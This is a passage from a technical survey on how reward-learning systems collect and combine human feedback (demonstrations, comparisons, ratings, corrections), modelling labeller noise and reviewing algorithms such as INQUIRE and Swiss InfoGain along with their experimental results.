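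Suppose a labeller has a β of 2 in the first half of a shift and 0.5 in the second. For pairs one point apart, pooling the answers gives an estimated β of about 1.1. The system will then give the early answers too little weight and the late ones far too much. Overweighting the late answers is the more harmful error. Calibrating only at the start of the shift would be worse, since the assumed β would be four times the true value by the end.

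Developers can reduce this problem by spreading repeats and golden questions over the whole shift and shuffling the order of the forms. Otherwise the form that always comes last will look unreliable because labellers are tired by then. Fitting a separate β for every labeller, form and hour would take too many questions, so Metz and colleagues suggest building β from a weighted sum of terms for the form, the task, the stage of training and the user.

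Tiredness or distress might also push labellers' judgements in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers under strain may prefer different responses, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. If labellers work under the same conditions, the shift could affect them all, so they would still agree with each other and adding more of them wouldn't average it out. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it.

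## Algorithms that choose the form of each question

A system that picks the form as it learns has to weigh demonstrations, comparisons and the other forms against each other before every question. The algorithms that do this run roughly the same loop:

1. For each form, find the most promising question.
2. Score the forms, allowing for what each costs, and pick the best.
3. Put the question to the labeller.
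4. Update the estimate of what the labeller values, and return to step 1.

The methods differ most in how they score the forms. Some use a model of how people respond to predict the gain from each form. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots, and Goldberger and Rudi do it for finding the best few items in a pool. Others score each form by how well earlier answers in that form worked out. *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer and Riezler, 2019) does this for machine translation, and *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) does it for robots that must avoid damaging things.

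Scoring each form of feedback by its past results can remove the need for a β, but the system has to try each form first. Past results can also be poor predictors, because a first demonstration may teach the system a lot and a second almost nothing.

### One table for four forms

Fitzgerald's algorithm, INQUIRE, lets a robot ask for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or an approval. A movement's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as a spacecraft's speed and distance from the landing pad, and the robot has to learn the weights. The robot can't choose the position it starts from when it asks a question.

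The robot starts with many random sets of weights, each a hypothesis about what the labeller values. It generates a sample of random movements from its current position to represent everything it could do. For each movement and each hypothesis, it calculates exp(β × value) once and stores the result in a table. It can then use the same table for every form of question, which keeps the computation manageable.

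For example, suppose there are three movements, and under one hypothesis their entries are 6, 3 and 1.

| Reply | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers the first movement to the second | 6 / (6 + 3) | 0.67 |
| Demonstrates the first | 6 / (6 + 3 + 1) | 0.60 |
| Approves the first | 6 / (6 + 3 + 1) | 0.60 |
| Corrects the second into the first | 6 / (6 + 3) | 0.67 |

The robot repeats these calculations for every hypothesis, works out the expected information gain of each question, and keeps the best question in each form.

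Two rows of the table look doubtful. A yes gets the same probability as a demonstration, so INQUIRE treats it as meaning that this movement beats all the others, but the simulated teacher in the experiments approved anything above a fixed threshold. The probabilities for corrections also don't add up to 1. A teacher who corrects the second movement could change it to the first, leave it alone or change it to the third, and the formula gives these replies probabilities of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.25, which total 1.42. Unscaled, these figures would make corrections look too informative. The program may rescale them, since with equal costs it chose no corrections in three of its four tasks.

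After each reply, INQUIRE draws new random sets of weights and adjusts each set step by step to fit all the replies so far. The resulting hypotheses fit well but aren't a sample from the updated probabilities, so their spread may understate how unsure the robot should be.

### What INQUIRE asked for

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks, with 20 questions per run and a simulated teacher that always gave the best available reply. In three of the tasks (controlling a simple physical system, landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings), INQUIRE asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though in the landing task it occasionally went back to demonstrations. In the fourth task, which was to estimate eight numbers directly, demonstrations weren't available, and INQUIRE asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and comparisons after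 that.

This resembles the demonstrations-first rule, except that a single demonstration was usually enough.

On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned the weights more accurately and performed better than systems that used only one form of question. It also beat DemPref, a method from Palan's team that collects three demonstrations and then comparisons. Its lead was clearest when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same position.

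DemPref is a weak baseline in that setting because its second and third demonstrations mostly repeat the first. It also picks its comparisons by volume removal, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the form of each question from the benefit of choosing better pairs. A stricter test would have run INQUIRE against a fixed schedule of one demonstration followed by comparisons chosen for information gain, which is close to the sequence INQUIRE ended up using.

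INQUIRE also uses a β of 20 for every form. At that setting, the formula gives a labeller an 88% chance of picking the better of two movements even when their values differ by only 0.1. This suits a teacher who never makes mistakes. It would probably be far too high for real people, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Fitzgerald's team acknowledges that people's mistakes will depend on the form and recommends a separate value for each.

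### Dividing by the logarithm of cost

INQUIRE can also account for the cost of each form of feedback. The researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for an approval. They then divided each form's expected gain by the logarithm of its cost, which penalises high-cost forms much less than dividing by the cost itself would.

| Form | Cost | Penalty relative to approval, dividing by cost | Penalty relative to approval, dividing by log of cost |
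| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | 20 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Correction | 15 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Comparison | 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Approval | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose a demonstration is expected to provide 1 bit of information and an approval 0.4 bits. The approval provides more information per unit of cost, at 0.08 bits against 0.05. But INQUIRE's rule scores the demonstration higher, at 0.33 against 0.25, so it asks for the demonstration.

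The rule also depends on the unit of cost. If the costs were converted from minutes to seconds, they would become 1,200 and 300, and the penalty on a demonstration would fall from 1.9 times that on an approval to 1.2 times. A form that costs 1 unit can't be scored, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, and one that costs less than 1 unit gets a negative score. An information rate has neither problem, because a change of unit affects every form equally.

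With these costs, INQUIRE asked for more approvals, at the start in the physical system task, in the middle in the estimation task and throughout in the landing task. It also had the best average accuracy relative to total cost. But that measure uses plain costs, so a rule that divided by plain cost might have done better.

### When demonstrations were enough

Callaghan, one of INQUIRE's developers, later got less encouraging results in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (2023). The study used a version of the pizza task with six features and let the system choose the form of each question by information gain alone. The simulated teacher and the learner each used one of three reward formulas, giving nine combinations. The table shows the final reward when both used the same formula, averaged over ten sessions of 20 questions.

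| Reward formula | Demonstrations only | Comparisons only | Form chosen by the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A weight for each feature | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.999 |
| Weights for low, middle and high values of each feature | 0.999 | 0.695 | 0.999 |
| A weight and an ideal value for each feature | 0.998 | 0.839 | 0.926 |

Demonstrations alone did better than choosing the form in six of the nine combinations, tied in two and did worse in one. Results varied a lot between sessions, so most of the individual gaps mean little, but there's no sign that choosing the form improved the final pizza.

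One possible explanation for why the system did worse with more options is that some of the information it gained about the teacher's values didn't affect where the toppings go. In the last row of the table, the system typically began with demonstrations and then moved to comparisons, which may have been a mistake in this task.

However, these results ignore the effort required of people, which is the main reason to avoid demonstrations. Callaghan makes the same point and warns against concluding that robots should ask only for demonstrations.

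Callaghan also had 11 people teach the system both the pizza task and the landing task, with ten questions in each. The study compared two reward formulas. The system chose the form of every question, so the results can't show whether choosing the form helped. Generating good movements for the landing task took minutes per question, too long for a person to wait, so the system had to use a set of 2,200 stored movements.

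### Asking about items near the cut-off

Goldberger and Rudi score questions differently because they only need to name the best k items on a fixed budget, and learning more about items that are clearly in or clearly out of that set helps little.

An existing method called the knowledge gradient scores each question by how much one reply would improve the selection if the system had to make it immediately afterwards. With yes-or-no replies, every question can score zero even when the selection is still very uncertain. This happens because a single reply can change the estimates only by a limited amount, so once the leading k items are far enough ahead, no single reply could change the selection.

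Goldberger and Rudi instead score the expected loss from misplaced items. Their system sets a cut-off so that, on average, k items lie above it. Each selected item adds the expected amount by which its true value falls below the cut-off, and each unselected item adds the expected amount by which its true value exceeds it. These amounts count as zero when the true value is on the correct side of the cut-off. The system asks the question that reduces the total most per unit of cost.

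Suppose the uncertainty about an item is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a question would reduce the standard deviation to 0.8. If the item's estimate is at the cut-off, its expected damage falls from 0.40 to 0.32. If the estimate is 2 units above the cut-off, the expected damage falls from 0.0085 to 0.0016. The question reduces expected damage by almost 12 times as much for the borderline item, although it reduces uncertainty by the same amount in both cases.

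The score also covers items that the question doesn't mention. If A has beaten B, and C has beaten D, then a win for B over C also raises the estimate for A and lowers the one for D. After these comparisons, even a thumbs up for B changes the estimates for the other three, so an algorithm that considered only B would undervalue that rating.

Near the end of the budget, the system switches to the knowledge gradient, because preparing for later questions has no benefit when none remain. In simulations, the combined method beat the few existing methods for this problem.

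### Choosing where to ask, then how

Anand and Saisubramanian's adaptive feedback selection is for a robot that can already do its task but hasn't learned which side effects people object to. For example, it may be able to plan the shortest route across a room but not have learned to avoid knocking over a vase. The robot learns to classify actions as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10, and then plans routes that take the penalties into account.

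The robot first decides which situations to ask about. It groups situations with similar features, such as all the squares with a vase on a hard floor. After each round, it compares the labels it received with its predictions. The groups with the worst predictions get the most questions in the next round, and every group gets at least one.

It then picks the form f with the highest score:

ψ(f) / [V(f) × C(f)] + √[log t / (n(f) + ε)]

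Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in that form, C(f) is the cost, t is the number of the current round, and n(f) is how many times the person has answered in that form. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. V(f) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels from the latest answer in that form and the robot's predictions after training on those labels. This divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

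The square root is an exploration bonus, which is larger for forms that the robot has rarely used. In round 10, a form with one answer so far gets a bonus of 1.52, and a form with four answers gets 0.76.

The formula divides by V(f), so a higher V(f) lowers the score. This is puzzling because Anand and Saisubramanian call V(f) the information gain and say that the robot picks the most informative form. Suppose an approval has a ψ of 0.9, a cost of 1 and a V of 0.1, while a correction has a ψ of 0.6, a cost of 2 and a V of 0.5. The first part of the formula gives 9 for the approval and 0.6 for the correction. Multiplying by V instead would give 0.09 and 0.15, so the correction would score higher.

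Dividing by V could make sense if V measures what the robot still gets wrong after training, since the formula would then favour forms whose answers the robot has learned from successfully. But "information gain" doesn't usually mean that. V also starts at zero, so the first part of the formula is undefined until the robot has received an answer in that form. Anyone reusing the method should check what the code does.

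How the robot converts answers into labels also puts some forms at a disadvantage. When a person compares two actions, the robot labels the chosen one harmless and the other severely harmful. If both are safe, the person picks at random and the robot learns that a safe action is dangerous. This may partly explain why comparisons did poorly on their own in the simulations.

Corrections were the best single form in those simulations. When the researchers combined two forms, the better order depended on the task. Collecting demonstrations before corrections worked better for pushing a box past hazards, but collecting them after corrections worked better for avoiding vases. This is a good reason to let a program find the order.

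In every simulated task, the full method incurred penalties similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, though sometimes by taking long detours. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, the 2026 journal version, reports that the method's routes in one navigation task had an average cost of 64.8, compared with 51.4 for a robot that knew the true penalties. The trained robot had probably learned to avoid some harmless ground.

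### A robot arm and 30 people

The journal version adds the best test so far of form selection with real people. Thirty participants taught a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting the objects in between. They could approve an action on a screen, compare two actions, or move the arm to correct an unsafe action or demonstrate a safe one. Before the main task, they practised each form and rated how much effort it took and how likely they were to answer in it. These ratings set the robot's values for C and ψ.

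Each participant taught the robot four times, using a different strategy for choosing questions each time, in an order that varied between people. One strategy was the full method. Another, based on the work of Ghosal's team, used an estimate of β to choose the form of each question. The other two were versions of the full method with one part removed. One always asked for demonstrations, and the other asked about random situations.

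| Strategy | Mean penalty (standard error) | Workload, from 1 to 7 | Robot's competence, from 1 to 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Form chosen using β | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Random situations | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 | 5.88 |

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* concludes that the full method caused less harm than all three alternatives, but reports no significance test for the penalties. The method's lead over the β-based strategy is 1.17 points, about one standard error. If the two were equally good on average, a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time.

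Although the full method had a lower average penalty, it must have left some people with a robot that did more harm than the β-based one. The β-based robot got a penalty of exactly 5 in every session, which is the penalty for one mild accident. The full method's standard error was 1.21 with 30 people, which means a standard deviation of about 6.6. If no session had gone above 5, the standard deviation couldn't have been more than 2.5.

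The gaps to the other two strategies are several standard errors wide, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Asking about random situations raised the penalty by 7.7 points and using only demonstrations raised it by 6.7, so choosing which situations to ask about mattered at least as much as choosing the form. The study doesn't show that every fixed form would do as badly as demonstrations. Corrections, the best single form in the simulations, would have been a stronger baseline.

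The evidence that the method reduces effort is weak. Workload differed significantly across the four strategies overall, but the full method wasn't significantly less demanding than any other. The only two strategies that differed significantly from each other were random situations and the β-based strategy (p = 0.033). Among the forms of feedback, people found approvals less demanding than demonstrations (2.11 against 2.62, p = 0.026), and no other pair differed significantly.

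People rated the robot as significantly more competent after the full method than after random situations or demonstrations only, but not significantly more competent than after the β-based method. They also didn't report a significantly better match between the forms the robot chose and the forms they preferred.

### Paying for improvement in translation

Kreutzer and Riezler's system learns from experience which kind of help is worth its cost. They started with a German-to-English translation model trained on general text and adapted it to TED talks. For each sentence, a second neural network, the regulator, reads the German text and the model's translation and picks one of up to four options:

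- a full correction
- an error marking, in which a person marks the parts that are right
- self-training, in which the model learns from its own translation
- skipping the sentence

The model trains on a batch of 32 sentences, and the program measures how much its translations of a separate set of sentences improved. The regulator then receives this reward for each choice:

improvement / (cost + α)

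A correction counts as one unit of effort per character edited, and a marking counts as one unit per word marked. Self-training and skipping count as zero. The constant α, set to 1, prevents division by zero.

In two examples from the paper, a correction cost 59 and a marking cost 9. Suppose the correction improved the model by 0.06 points, the marking by 0.02, and self-training on a sentence by 0.005. The rewards would be 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, so self-training would be chosen although it improved the model least. If α were 10, the marking would be chosen instead, so the choice of form depends heavily on this constant.

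The regulators did learn to prefer cheap options. The table shows the results on new TED talks, with human feedback simulated from reference translations.

| Training | BLEU | Cost in edits and clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 24.84 | 0 |
| Corrections only | 25.60 | 417,000 |
| Markings only | 25.10 | 32,000 |
| Self-training only | 25.33 | 0 |
| Regulator: corrections or markings | 25.27 | 88,000 |
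| Regulator: the same, plus self-training | 25.23 | 18,000 |
| Regulator: the same, plus skipping | 25.23 | 68,000 |

Kreutzer and Riezler emphasise that a regulator got more than half of the improvement from full corrections with up to 23 times less simulated human labour. But on this test, self-training alone scored slightly higher than all three regulators and needed no human feedback, so using that labour brought no visible benefit.

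The method looked better on literary books, where the regulators chose options without being trained further. The regulator that could choose only between corrections and markings reached 15.00 BLEU, against 14.87 for corrections alone and 14.73 for self-training, and it needed about a seventh of the human effort that corrections alone did. The researchers suggest that the books' reference translations are less literal and so make worse corrections. However, these are single runs, and the gaps are small.

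The regulator doesn't seem to have learned which sentences need which kind of help. Its behaviour closely matched ε-greedy with ε at 0.25, a much simpler rule that ignores the sentence. It picks the option with the best average reward so far 75% of the time and one of the others at random 25% of the time. This may be because all 32 choices in a batch share one measured improvement, so the regulator gets no information about which of them caused it. A developer could probably get similar results from the simpler rule, but would have to find a good value of ε.

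The accounting also leaves out the existing human translations of 2,385 sentences, which the program used to measure improvement. A project without such translations would have to pay for them or for human judgements of the model's progress.

### Chatbots: a different pair instead of a different form

No published method appears to switch between forms of question while it collects people's preferences about chatbot answers. Goldberger and Rudi mention that their method could rank language models, but finding the best of several finished models is a different task from collecting data to train one.

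Several recent systems collect more than one form of feedback, but either the user chooses the form or the system's design fixes it in advance. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's chatbot comparison site, where users can react to single messages or vote for one of two conversations. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) presents a system that uses comparisons to learn which language model suits a user. The user can also add a comment, such as "I need a cheap model", at any point. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), the labeller makes a choice, then sees plain-language statements of what the system would infer from it and can confirm or edit them. The two steps always come in this order.

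Practical obstacles may explain the gap. INQUIRE's table works because a sample of random movements can represent everything a robot might do, but nobody can usefully sample every answer a person might write. Labelling teams also work in large batches with one interface, and common training methods such as DPO are designed for pairs of answers. Switching between forms of feedback may also save less time with chatbots than with robots, since a labeller who has read two long answers can give a second form of feedback on them with little extra work.

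Adaptive methods for chatbots and other generative models usually ask only for comparisons and vary what people compare. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025), for instance, has users compare unfinished outputs, such as prompts that begin "A painting of" and "A photo of".

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapt the Swiss tournament used in chess, where players with similar scores meet in each round. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, scores each possible pair of items by p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the first item wins. The score is highest when p is 0.5, and the method drops pairs whose outcome is already predictable.

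The paper tested Swiss InfoGain on 100 simulated items with known values and measured how well the estimates correlated with those values. The usual approach of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain. The paper is less clear about how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain needed, implying about 550 in one experiment and giving an average of just under 2,500 in another. Its claim of 86% greater efficiency fits the larger figure.

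The score p(1 − p) measures only how unpredictable the reply is, so it can be high for a question whose answer would add almost nothing to what is known about the items, such as a comparison of two items that people have already compared 50 times and found equal. This matters less in a short tournament, where most items are still uncertain.

Even a good rule for choosing pairs may help less with real chatbot answers than with simulated items. In this simulation, a comparison gives no information about items that have never been in a pair, whereas a reward model can apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones. This may partly explain why random pairs have been hard to beat in experiments with modern language models. As Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos acknowledge, random pairs are also more practical in one respect, because developers can prepare all of them before labelling starts, whereas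 in a tournament they need the results of each round to set up the next.

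## Training on mixed answers and testing whether switching pays

Developers who collect several forms of feedback have to fit one reward model to all of them. They also need to know whether the mixture was worth the extra work, since using one form is simpler and sometimes just as good.

### One value, several response models

The usual approach gives each item a single value and treats each form of feedback as a different noisy report on that value. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality coefficient of βc. Ratings follow the ordered logit model with a coefficient of βr, except that each labeller can now have their own thresholds. If σ is the logistic function and t(l, k) is labeller l's threshold for a score of at least k, then

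P(labeller l gives A a score of k) = σ(βr × [s(A) − t(l, k)]) − σ(βr × [s(A) − t(l, k+1)])

For the lowest score the first term is 1, and for the highest score the second term is 0. If the labellers' errors are independent, the probability of the whole data set, called the joint likelihood, is a product:

L = [product of P over all comparisons] × [product of P over all ratings]

Developers adjust the reward model to maximize L, as they do with comparisons alone, but now they also fit the thresholds and coefficients. They usually include a prior, which stops an item that wins all its comparisons from getting an infinite value.

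*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used a likelihood of this kind to learn which gaits people liked in a walking exoskeleton. Three people labelled each of 40 gaits from "very bad" to "good", and could also say whether they preferred it to the previous one. Gaits below the lowest threshold were ones the person never wanted to repeat, and the algorithm was designed to avoid them. The team fixed the thresholds and noise levels in advance because estimating them along the way can take a lot of computation.

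Other forms of feedback can be added to the product in the same way. *MAVRL* (2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. In its grid-world example, demonstrations left uncertainty over large areas away from the expert's routes, while stops showed what to avoid but little about where to go. *The Benefits of Diversity* proves that its conversion of ratings into comparisons still works if each form has its own response law.

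If each labeller has separate thresholds, forty labellers using a five-point scale need 160 of them. A simpler version uses four shared thresholds plus one number per labeller for strictness, or 44 numbers in all. For thumbs up or down, Goldberger and Rudi show that once the spread of the values is fixed, three figures determine the rest: how often a comparison of two random items is right, how often a rating is right, and what share of items get a thumbs up.

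### Three items, two comparisons and two ratings

Suppose two labellers both prefer A to B, and nobody compares C with anything. On a three-point scale, the first labeller gives B a 2 and the second gives C a 2. Earlier ratings have shown that the first labeller is lenient, with thresholds at −1 and 1, and the second is strict, with thresholds at 0 and 2. β is 2 for comparisons and 1 for ratings. The table lists three hypotheses about the values, each with the same prior probability.

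| Values of A, B, C | Both comparisons | Rating of B | Rating of C | Joint likelihood | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.776 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.166 | 59% |
| 3, 2, 3 | 0.776 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.038 | 13% |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.776 | 0.462 | 0.222 | 0.079 | 28% |

The comparisons can't distinguish between the hypotheses, because A scores one point above B under every hypothesis and each click therefore has a probability of σ(2), or 0.881. The second hypothesis adds two points to every score, and the third changes only C's score. The ratings are evidence against both.

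If the system ignored the difference in strictness and used the lenient labeller's thresholds for both labellers, a score of 2 would fit a C of 1 and a C of −1 equally well, and the first and third hypotheses would tie at 47%.

### What ratings fix and comparisons leave free

The example shows that comparison data lacks a zero point and doesn't give the distance between groups of items that nobody has compared with each other.

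Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, prove that ratings close the first gap in their model, where one quality between 0 and 1 determines both an item's average rating and its chances in a ranking. But their judges all share one rating scale. If every labeller has free thresholds, adding two points to all the values and all the thresholds leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developers still have to choose a zero point. They could set the average threshold for "acceptable" to zero, so that a value of zero means a typical labeller would only just accept the answer.

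The second gap is a bigger problem for chatbots than it sounds, because labellers normally compare two answers to the same prompt, which makes every prompt a separate group. Adding five points to the score of every answer about bread, and none to the answers about tax, leaves all the comparisons exactly as probable as before. A neural reward model will still produce some offset between the two prompts, but the comparisons contain no direct evidence for it. This matters to a developer who wants to find the prompts that the chatbot handles badly, though not to one who only wants to pick the best answer to a single prompt.

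Ratings let us compare answers to different prompts, provided the same people rate answers to both. If one labeller rates only answers about bread and another only answers about tax, a low average for tax could mean bad answers or a strict labeller. Villemaud and Sankagiri show that ranking items from ratings takes significantly more questions when each user's threshold, or strictness, is unknown than when it is known.

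Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings using both comparisons and ratings. The experts agreed more when comparing, so the team used comparisons to order the paintings and used those with consistent ratings as anchors for a five-point scale. With the anchors, two methods of turning the comparisons into scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. Some of that improvement is automatic, because both methods pull the same anchors towards the same scores. The result shows that the anchors make the scale more stable, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are right.

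### A unified scale for image quality

The best-tested precedent comes from research on how people see distorted images and video. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) combines a Thurstone model for comparisons with a simpler model for ratings. The simpler model treats a rating as a continuous number with normally distributed noise and assumes a linear relationship between ratings and values, so it has no thresholds. One unit on the resulting scale is the difference at which 75% of people pick the better image.

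Their key parameter, c, is the noise in ratings divided by the noise in comparisons. It was 1.5 for a set of compressed videos and 1.24 for TID2013, a large collection of distorted images, but 0.8 for LIVE, another image collection. So which form is noisier varies by dataset, even within one field.

The straight-line assumption was fairly accurate. Ratings and comparison-based values correlated at 0.98 for the videos and about 0.90 for TID2013. Adding the ratings hardly changed the values in either case, probably because the ratings were noisier than the comparisons and, for TID2013, there were far fewer of them.

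The ratings were more useful for linking separate groups of comparisons. The original TID2013 comparisons formed such groups, and the team had to collect 15,000 more to join them. In a simulation, the team then split the comparisons into two separate groups, dropped 20% of the ratings and fitted the comparisons and remaining ratings together. With 30 simulated people, the error was 0.126, against 0.116 for fully linked comparisons that took about the same time. So ratings can replace the awkward comparisons between different pictures with a small loss of accuracy.

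Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also reanalysed four of Shah's Mechanical Turk tasks, where the right answers are known. The table gives the root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Task | Ratings | Comparisons | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distances between cities | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Ages from photographs | 0.442 | Not linked | 0.388 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 |
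| Spelling mistakes | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 |

Training on all the data from both groups of workers still gave worse results than training on the better single form in two of the four tasks. In simulations with equal labelling time, where the mixture had half of the people rating and half comparing, the less noisy form alone did best in every scenario. The mixture usually came between the two single forms. Mixing is reasonable if you don't know which form is noisier, but a short pilot could show which it is.

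The paper suggests using ratings if the pilot gives a c below 1 and comparisons if c is above 1, but this ignores how long each answer takes. By the break-even rule for a long list of similar items, comparisons are better when c is above 1.25, if both take equally long. In the TID2013 experiments, a rating took 7.7 seconds and a comparison 3.4, which lowers the threshold to 0.83.

Later projects have kept the basic idea. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a data set of compressed videos, adapts a Thurstone-based method of this kind to the Bradley–Terry model. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) collects ratings first, then comparisons only for pairs the ratings left ambiguous, with the undistorted original as a fixed reference.

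### Sharing a network instead of a value

A joint likelihood assumes that all forms of feedback measure the same thing. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser arrangement for language models, in which one network processes the answer and feeds two small output layers. One layer learns from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry penalty, and the other is trained with squared error to predict ratings of several qualities. The comparisons and ratings can come from different prompts.

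The team compared this shared network with two separately trained reward models whose scores were combined. When each system had to pick the best of many answers, the combined models did worse than a comparison model alone because the ratings model was weak. The shared network did better than both. Using only its comparison layer worked about as well as averaging its comparison and ratings layers, so the ratings seem to have helped mainly by improving the part of the network that both layers share. A larger reward model, not a person, judged the answers in these tests.

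This differs from the HelpSteer2 recipe, which trained on ratings first and comparisons afterwards. Neither method needs a shared zero point, but a developer who wants one calibrated score still has to decide whether to trust the ratings or the comparisons.

### One form drowns out the other

A form of feedback with more answers should usually have more influence on training, but rows in the data set aren't always separate answers. If developers turn 100 ratings into every possible comparison, they get up to 4,950 rows from 100 human judgements, and a few hundred direct comparisons will have little effect. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) avoids this by giving each direct comparison a weight of 1 and all the comparisons derived from one rating a total weight of 0.5, however many there are.

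Units can cause the same problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, a prediction that is off by 10 points has a squared error of 100, while a comparison to which the model assigns even odds has a penalty of 0.69. If the developers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the squared error falls to 0.01 and the ratings have almost no influence on training. The likelihood avoids this problem because it divides the squared error by twice the noise variance. With a noise standard deviation of 15 points, the penalty is 100/450, or 0.22, on either scale.

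A simple way to check the weights is to retrain without the form of feedback that has less data. If nothing changes, even for items where that form provides most of the evidence, the weights are probably wrong. But there may be nothing to fix if the form makes no difference because it is also much noisier, as with the image ratings above.

### The forms measure different things

If adding ratings makes the reward model worse at predicting held-out comparisons, the ratings may be noisier than βr implies, in which case lowering βr should fix most of the problem. Another possible cause is that labellers reward different qualities when rating than when comparing, as the Alpaca study hinted. In that case, lowering βr only limits the harm, and collecting more ratings won't help because the difference won't average out as noise would.

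Developers can look for the second problem by averaging many ratings per item and checking the averages against values fitted to comparisons alone. If the problem is present, the items with the largest differences should have something in common, such as length or a friendly tone.

Contradictions between people's ratings and rankings are weak evidence that the two measure different things. Pearce and Erosheva studied a grant panel in which 17 reviewers rated 25 proposals and then ranked their top six. Only one reviewer's ranking fully agreed with their own ratings. The reviewers may have had different things in mind at the two stages, but with many similar proposals, small random errors would also produce contradictions. If the contradictions point in the same direction across reviewers, random error is a less likely explanation, and separate output layers are safer than a shared value.

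### The selector trusts the wrong form

A system that keeps choosing one form of feedback because it underestimates that form's noise may never collect enough of the other forms to discover its mistake. The mistake can still be detected from the replies it does collect, because their average surprise should match the entropy the model predicted over many replies. The surprise of a reply is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

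For pairs that are truly one point apart, a model that assumes a β of 3 predicts an average surprise of 0.28 bits, but the actual average will be 1.23 bits if the true β is 1. On real data the model's values will also be wrong, so developers should compare predicted and actual surprise on repeated questions or on items with known values. Asking perhaps a tenth of the questions in a randomly chosen form lets developers keep collecting evidence about every form.

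Goldberger and Rudi ran simulations in which the system assumed the wrong accuracy for people's answers. When people were less accurate than assumed in both forms of feedback, the system's selections were no worse than with the correct figures, and slightly better in two of three settings. When people were much more accurate than assumed, the loss from choosing the wrong items rose by 41% and 74% in the two larger settings. After a run of thumbs ups, the system classed some items as good too early and moved on to comparisons before it had rated the rest. These tests changed the accuracy of both forms together, so they don't cover the more worrying case, in which the system is wrong about only one form and therefore favors the worse one.

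### Labellers slow down after a switch

Psychologists have measured how much switching slows people down in simple laboratory tasks. In *Modality compatibility in task switching depends on processing codes and task demands*, people took 809 milliseconds to respond after switching tasks and 726 when the task stayed the same. *The role of response modalities in cognitive task representations* found a delay even when people made the same judgement and changed only how they responded.

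A delay of 83 milliseconds is nothing next to several minutes of reading. But a labeller who moves from ratings to comparisons may also have to recall a different set of guidelines, and these experiments don't show how long that takes. Developers can measure it from their own logs. *The Effects of a 12-Month Weight Loss Intervention on Cognitive Outcomes*, which used a switching task as one of its tests, distinguishes two figures:

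- the switching cost, which is the extra time after a switch compared with repeats in the same mixed session
- the mixing cost, which is the extra time per answer in a mixed session compared with a session that has only one task

The mixing cost is the one to budget for, because people may be slower throughout a mixed session, not just right after a switch.

Working in blocks reduces the time lost to switching. If an answer takes 60 seconds and each switch adds 20, switching before every answer increases the time by 33%, while switching after every 20 answers adds under 2%. But the system then learns from the replies less often. In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, splitting the budget into 32 rounds raised the loss by 5% to 8% compared with choosing every question separately. With four rounds, the increase was 31% to 145%. A few dozen rounds therefore looks like a sensible compromise, with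 all the ratings in each round coming before the comparisons.

### A fair test

The test should give each arm the same number of labeller hours. Equal numbers of answers would favour whichever form takes longest. All of labellers' time has to count, including the pilot, reading a second set of instructions, switching, and waiting for the system to choose the next question. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly addresses a related problem by comparing fixed and pilot-learned ways of choosing items at the same total number of labels, counting pilot labels towards the total.

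The choice of baseline matters even more. In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, ratings alone led to losses between 1.3 and 15.9 times as large as those of the full method, so mixing looks much better when ratings alone are the baseline. But comparisons alone did about as well as the full method when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. Mixing had an advantage over comparisons alone when a comparison cost three times as much.

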